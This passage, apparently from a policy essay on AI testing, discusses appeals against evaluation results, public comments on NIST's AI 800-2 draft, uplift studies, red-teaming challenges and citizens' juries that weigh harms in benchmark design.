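The reviewers also need to be independent of the testers. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In a unit that small, few people would be both qualified and uninvolved in the test. The Commission could instead use members of its scientific panel who had not helped to test the same model.

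Large companies can pay for better experts and more appeals. Small ones may also risk a larger share of their turnover, because the €15 million limit on fines is 15% for a company with €100 million in sales, while the limit for a very large company is 3%. Public money for the reviewers would help, as would a deposit that the company gets back if its objection succeeds. The agency should also apply every correction to every model that took the test, whoever found the error. This happened in the pyramid case, where one student's objection raised the scores of a quarter of a million others.

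A fairer appeals system would still favour developers, because they look only for mistakes that hurt them. In 2003 a teacher's objection led the College Board to drop a faulty PSAT question and raise almost 500,000 scores. It changed only the scores that improved, according to *PSAT scores raised to fix error* (Li, 2003). That was kind to the students and did little harm. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same policy would let a model keep a pass it got only because the answer key was wrong. Reviewers should therefore mark all the models again after each correction, and the agency should act on the new results whether scores rise or fall.

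## What the public can contribute

The public can influence a test while officials are still deciding what to measure and how, whereas an appeal can correct a test only after the test has produced a wrong result. People can comment on a draft, contribute test items, attack a model to expose its faults, discuss the issues in a group of randomly chosen citizens, or sit on the board that governs the test.

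| Kind of input | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a draft | The wording of guidance and the steps it recommends | Officials can ignore them |
| Items and attacks | The content of the test and the list of known faults | Contributors don't decide how much each item counts |
| Citizens' deliberation | The priorities, the weights and the acceptable level of risk | It takes months and is usually only advisory |
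| Seats on a board | The purpose, budget, threshold and retirement of the test | Other members can easily outvote one or two lay people |

Only board members vote on the test itself, and even a vote may have little effect. The US Food and Drug Administration usually gives a consumer representative a voting seat on its committees of outside advisers, but it can disregard their advice. American rules on research with human subjects give review boards more power. An institution's board must include someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution, and the board can stop a study. A government could let a similar board reject an AI test's purpose or threshold while leaving the items to specialists.

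### The comments on NIST AI 800-2

NIST has mostly involved the public by asking for comments. CAISI, its testing centre, released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments by email until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft gives technical staff voluntary guidance on choosing and running automated benchmarks for language models and reporting the results.

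Testers should first define what they want to measure and say how they will use the result, then check whether each benchmark measures that or only a stand-in for it. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that CAISI thinks benchmarks work best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, and less well for subjective tasks and tasks that people and models do together.

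Testers should make benchmark results comparable between models, keep the test conditions close to real use and control the cost. CAISI treats the choice of whether to allow internet access as especially important, because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. Testers should also report a margin of error and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. CAISI suggests publishing results for individual items, and lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. Testers who followed this advice would avoid many of the faults that Bean and colleagues found in published benchmarks.

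CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, though it warned that the law might require their disclosure. The public therefore knows mainly about the comments that people posted themselves. The Box Commons, a little-known group, asked CAISI in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to consider readers without technical training, since insurers and certifiers increasingly rely on evaluation results. Two longer comments came from a civil-rights coalition and researchers at Princeton University.

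The coalition had 18 members, including the privacy group EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Its leader, the National Fair Housing Alliance, had applied NIST's draft guidance to the question of whether language models steer homebuyers of different races towards different houses. The alliance concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when testers define what to measure and why. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) explains that a well-run evaluation can still miss the worst harms if nobody thought to look for them.

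The coalition wanted tests in fields such as housing, lending and employment to look for two kinds of discrimination. In disparate treatment, a model gives different answers to people who differ only in a trait such as race, for example by showing different houses to a Black buyer and a white buyer with the same budget. In disparate impact, a model applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule hurts one group more. The coalition also asked for separate results for each group, new benchmarks for these fields, a role for legal staff in designing tests, and advice on what to do when a test reveals harm.

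In the housing trial, the alliance found that automated scoring missed invented facts and faulty instructions to the model, which staff noticed only by reading the raw data. The evaluation also used a second language model as judge, so it would stop working if that model's developer withdrew it. The letter gives no figures from the trial, so NIST could not tell from it how often the models steered buyers. Some of the requests were also hard for NIST to grant, because the coalition repeatedly asked it to "require" things in guidance that nobody has to follow, and because President Trump had ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact.

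The Princeton researchers asked for something more technical. They use "reliability" to mean a quality of the AI system, not of the test. It covers how consistently the system behaves, how well it handles small changes, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how serious its failures are.

An average score doesn't show how consistently an AI agent solves each task. Suppose two agents each average 70% on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70 tasks, while the second has a 70% chance of solving each one. If both try every task five times, the first will solve 70 tasks all five times, but the second will solve only about 17 that consistently, because 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. A company could avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it fails, but it could not predict when the second would fail.

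Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports results from 14 models tested in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The comment calls these findings preliminary, and all the models are now old. It asks NIST to recommend repeated runs, reworded instructions, and reports on the worst failures as well as average performance. It also asks NIST to treat the release of transcripts as essential for judging whether an agent is safe.

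NIST could accept most of this without a political decision, though running each task five times costs about five times as much. Rating the severity of failures does require a political decision. Princeton University's researchers had a language model rate how serious each violation was, but somebody first has to decide whether a wrong refund, for example, is minor or serious.

NIST appears not to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether any comment changed it. But the July advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the January draft, so testers in ten jurisdictions were getting recommendations built on it before NIST had answered its critics. The network also referred people who test AI agents to the Princeton team's paper on reliability. The referral may have had nothing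 to do with the team's comment, but it shows that researchers have other ways to reach officials, which a housing charity may lack.

### The draft on uplift studies

On 24 November 2026 NIST opened another draft for public comment, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. It covers uplift, which automated benchmarks cannot measure directly. People have 90 days to comment, until 22 February 2027, compared with 60 for AI 800-2.

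METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot uplift study. METR randomly assigned people to use one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours to speed up a program that gives a language model extra training. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The study measured the advantage of the newer model over the older one. To learn how much Fable 5 adds to a person's own skill, an official would need a third group with no AI model.

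Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 specialists who run such trials and found difficulties at every stage. The solutions they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks and records of exactly which version of each tool a study used.

But other people can also usefully comment on some of the choices in uplift studies, such as whether the participants should be students or experienced chemists, whether the comparison group may use a search engine, and how large an uplift is worrying. A chemist can't say from training alone whether the 16-point uplift in DualChem is too much to allow, because the answer depends on how much risk people will accept.

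### Trials of wider participation

Singapore has tried a more active kind of participation. In late 2024 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming challenge, in which people try to make a model misbehave. They brought 54 people from nine Asian countries together in Singapore, and more than 300 others joined online. The participants looked for stereotypes in four language models and found them both in English and in their own languages.

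People who live in a country are much better than a foreign research team at recognising its stereotypes, and IMDA wanted to use the challenge's results as material for future tests. But participants choose what to try, so 50 successful attacks may have come from 60 attempts or from 5,000, and the count is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will see the problem. To build a benchmark from the attacks, specialists have to turn them into fixed items, add cases where the model should have no difficulty, and write marking rules. The challenge gave officials evidence for designing tests, but it did not itself change an official test.

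Anyone could propose a task for BIG-bench, and some of those tasks are now part of Singapore's Moonshot toolkit. But nearly all the contributors were researchers.

Other projects have collected many people's judgements about the same items. In 2023, Aroyo and colleagues at Google had 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups rate the safety of 350 chatbot conversations for the DICES dataset. The ratings differed between groups, and the researchers kept every rating instead of giving each conversation a single "correct" label.

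Keeping a record of raters' disagreements matters more than having many raters. If 30% of the population consider a reply harmful, a panel of three that decides by majority will call it safe about 78% of the time. A panel of 123 will call it safe almost every time, so a larger panel hides the minority's objection more often. If testers report the percentages instead, the larger panel is better because it can estimate the 30% to within about eight points. However, DICES was a research project, and no agency had promised to use it.

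In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting rules and found that it showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own rules. However, the researchers measured this bias with the BBQ benchmark, which the public had no part in writing.

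Those participants voted online without hearing evidence or talking to each other. Members of a citizens' jury hear evidence and discuss it before they decide. Britain's data protection regulator and its partners held two such juries in 2019, with 18 people in each, to find out whether people would accept less accurate AI if it could explain its decisions. After five days, most jurors preferred accuracy for medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke. For hiring and criminal justice, they put more value on an explanation. The regulator drew on these findings in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, though that guidance is not a test.

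Larger exercises have often had less effect. Meta and Stanford University consulted 1,545 people in four countries about chatbots in 2023, and Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss AI over three weekends in 2024. Both carefully recorded what people thought, but neither had an official test to change.

Healthcare has a much stronger precedent. NICE, the body that recommends which treatments the health service in England should pay for, measures quality of life with the EQ-5D questionnaire. Specialists wrote its questions, which cover five subjects such as pain and mobility, but the public supplied the weights that turn the answers into a score. In 1993 interviewers asked roughly 3,000 people in Britain how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a particular state of illness. If someone answered seven, that state counted as 0.7 of full health. NICE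 used weights from these interviews for decades, so ordinary people's answers affected which medicines patients could get.

### Dividing the work

AI tests could use the same division of labour. The public would say which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would write the items, mark the answers and work out what the public's choices imply.

For example, the health ministry that wants to recommend chatbots for depression could ask a citizens' jury to compare two mistakes. One is failing to send someone in danger to an emergency line, and the other is sending someone there who doesn't need it. The jury decides that the first is 20 times as bad. If p is the probability that the person is in danger, the expected harm is 20p without a referral and 1 − p with one. A referral is therefore better when

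20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%.

Psychiatrists would then estimate p for each test message and use those estimates to write the answer key. If the jury had said four times as bad, the cutoff would have been 20%, and the correct answers to many messages would have changed. Jurors can choose between four and 20 times as bad without a medical degree, but they need to hear from people who have been in both situations.

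Testers often leave such choices to the organisation that pays for the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of hiring software. An employer may care more about missing strong candidates or more about letting weak ones through, and the network advises testers to take the business's aims into account. Job applicants would probably weigh those two mistakes differently, but they are not consulted.

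The ministry would still have to approve the jury's number, because 18 people chosen at random have no more public authority than 18 psychiatrists. The jury adds good evidence of what people would accept after thinking about it. For a hacking test, that evidence would mainly help to choose which systems to worry about most, such as hospitals or banks, and the specialists could do the rest.

### Harmful advice

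The division works less well when marking an item requires judging facts and values together. Suppose a man with depression tells a chatbot that his tablets make him feel numb and asks how to stop taking them. The chatbot explains that people usually reduce the dose gradually and advises him to see his doctor first. One psychiatrist marks this as harmful because some patients will skip the doctor and fall ill again. A former patient marks it as helpful because many people would otherwise stop overnight, and because feeling numb for years is also a harm.

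Researchers could settle part of this by finding out what patients do after reading such a reply. But someone would still have to decide how many relapses are too many. People's values also affect which facts they collect. A psychiatrist who does not consider numbness a harm will probably not count how many patients escape it.

Psychiatrists and patients should therefore mark such items together. The psychiatrists would estimate how often each outcome occurs, the patients would say how bad it is to live with, and each group could question the other. They will often agree. Where they don't, the team should keep both answers instead of dropping the item, and calculate the score with each answer.

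Suppose the panel agrees on 160 of 200 test messages and remains divided on the other 40. A chatbot gives acceptable replies to 150 of the 160. Of its replies to the disputed 40, the patients accept 30 and the psychiatrists accept 10. The chatbot therefore scores 90% (180 of 200) by the patients' judgement and 80% (160 of 200) by the psychiatrists'. The ministry's pass mark is 85%, so the result depends on whose judgement the ministry follows. It should make that choice openly and explain it. If the two scores had been 92% and 88%, the chatbot would have passed either way, without anyone having to resolve the dispute.

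This procedure gives up the separation between public and expert work for a minority of messages. It also takes more time and money, because patients have to be trained and paid. But the extra effort goes to the messages where values could change the result, and the specialists can mark the other 160 as usual.

### Objections to public involvement

Organised groups can take over an open process. When the US communications regulator proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for millions of them, and one college student had generated millions more opposing the repeal. Language models make fake comments even easier to produce. Repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger, so officials can limit the damage by treating comments as a source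 of reasons and evidence, not as votes.

Random selection protects a citizens' jury from being flooded by volunteers, but the organisers could still steer it through their choice of witnesses, so opposing groups should help choose them. Closed processes are no safer from capture. Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) that leading developers had a say in the framework, while the public could not learn which metrics it uses.

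Many lay people would write bad questions, but experts do too. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions that Scale AI helped to create. The research non-profit FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Any agency that invites contributions therefore has to check them all, including those from experts. Lay people can also be better than experts at some things, such as recognising a local insult or knowing how a patient would phrase a question.

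Public involvement also takes time. The two British juries took 180 person-days, not counting months of preparation, and a benchmark can become too easy while officials are still recruiting jurors. But people's views on the seriousness of a missed emergency change much more slowly than language models do, so the ministry could use one jury's weights for several sets of questions and call a new jury when a new danger appears, for example when chatbots start ordering medicines for their users.

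Keeping test items secret is a problem mainly for people who contribute or attack them. A public red-teaming challenge cannot directly supply items for a held-out test, because the developer may see every message that participants send to its model. Specialists would have to write new items about the same faults. Juries and boards can mostly work with invented or retired examples, because they can decide how to weigh a failure without seeing the live item.

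The hardest objection to answer is that officials may consult people and then do what they already intended. In the United States, an agency that makes a binding regulation normally has to respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down the regulation if it doesn't. Voluntary guidance such as AI 800-2 is exempt from this requirement, so NIST could discard every comment without giving a reason.

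Officials can take the public's advice seriously without accepting it. In 2006, most members of NICE's former 30-person Citizens Council wanted extra priority for patients in immediate danger of death. NICE declined and published its reasons, so others could dispute them. NIST already publishes the comments it receives on drafts of its encryption standards. After 22 February, it could do the same for the uplift draft and note beside each suggestion whether it changed the text and why.
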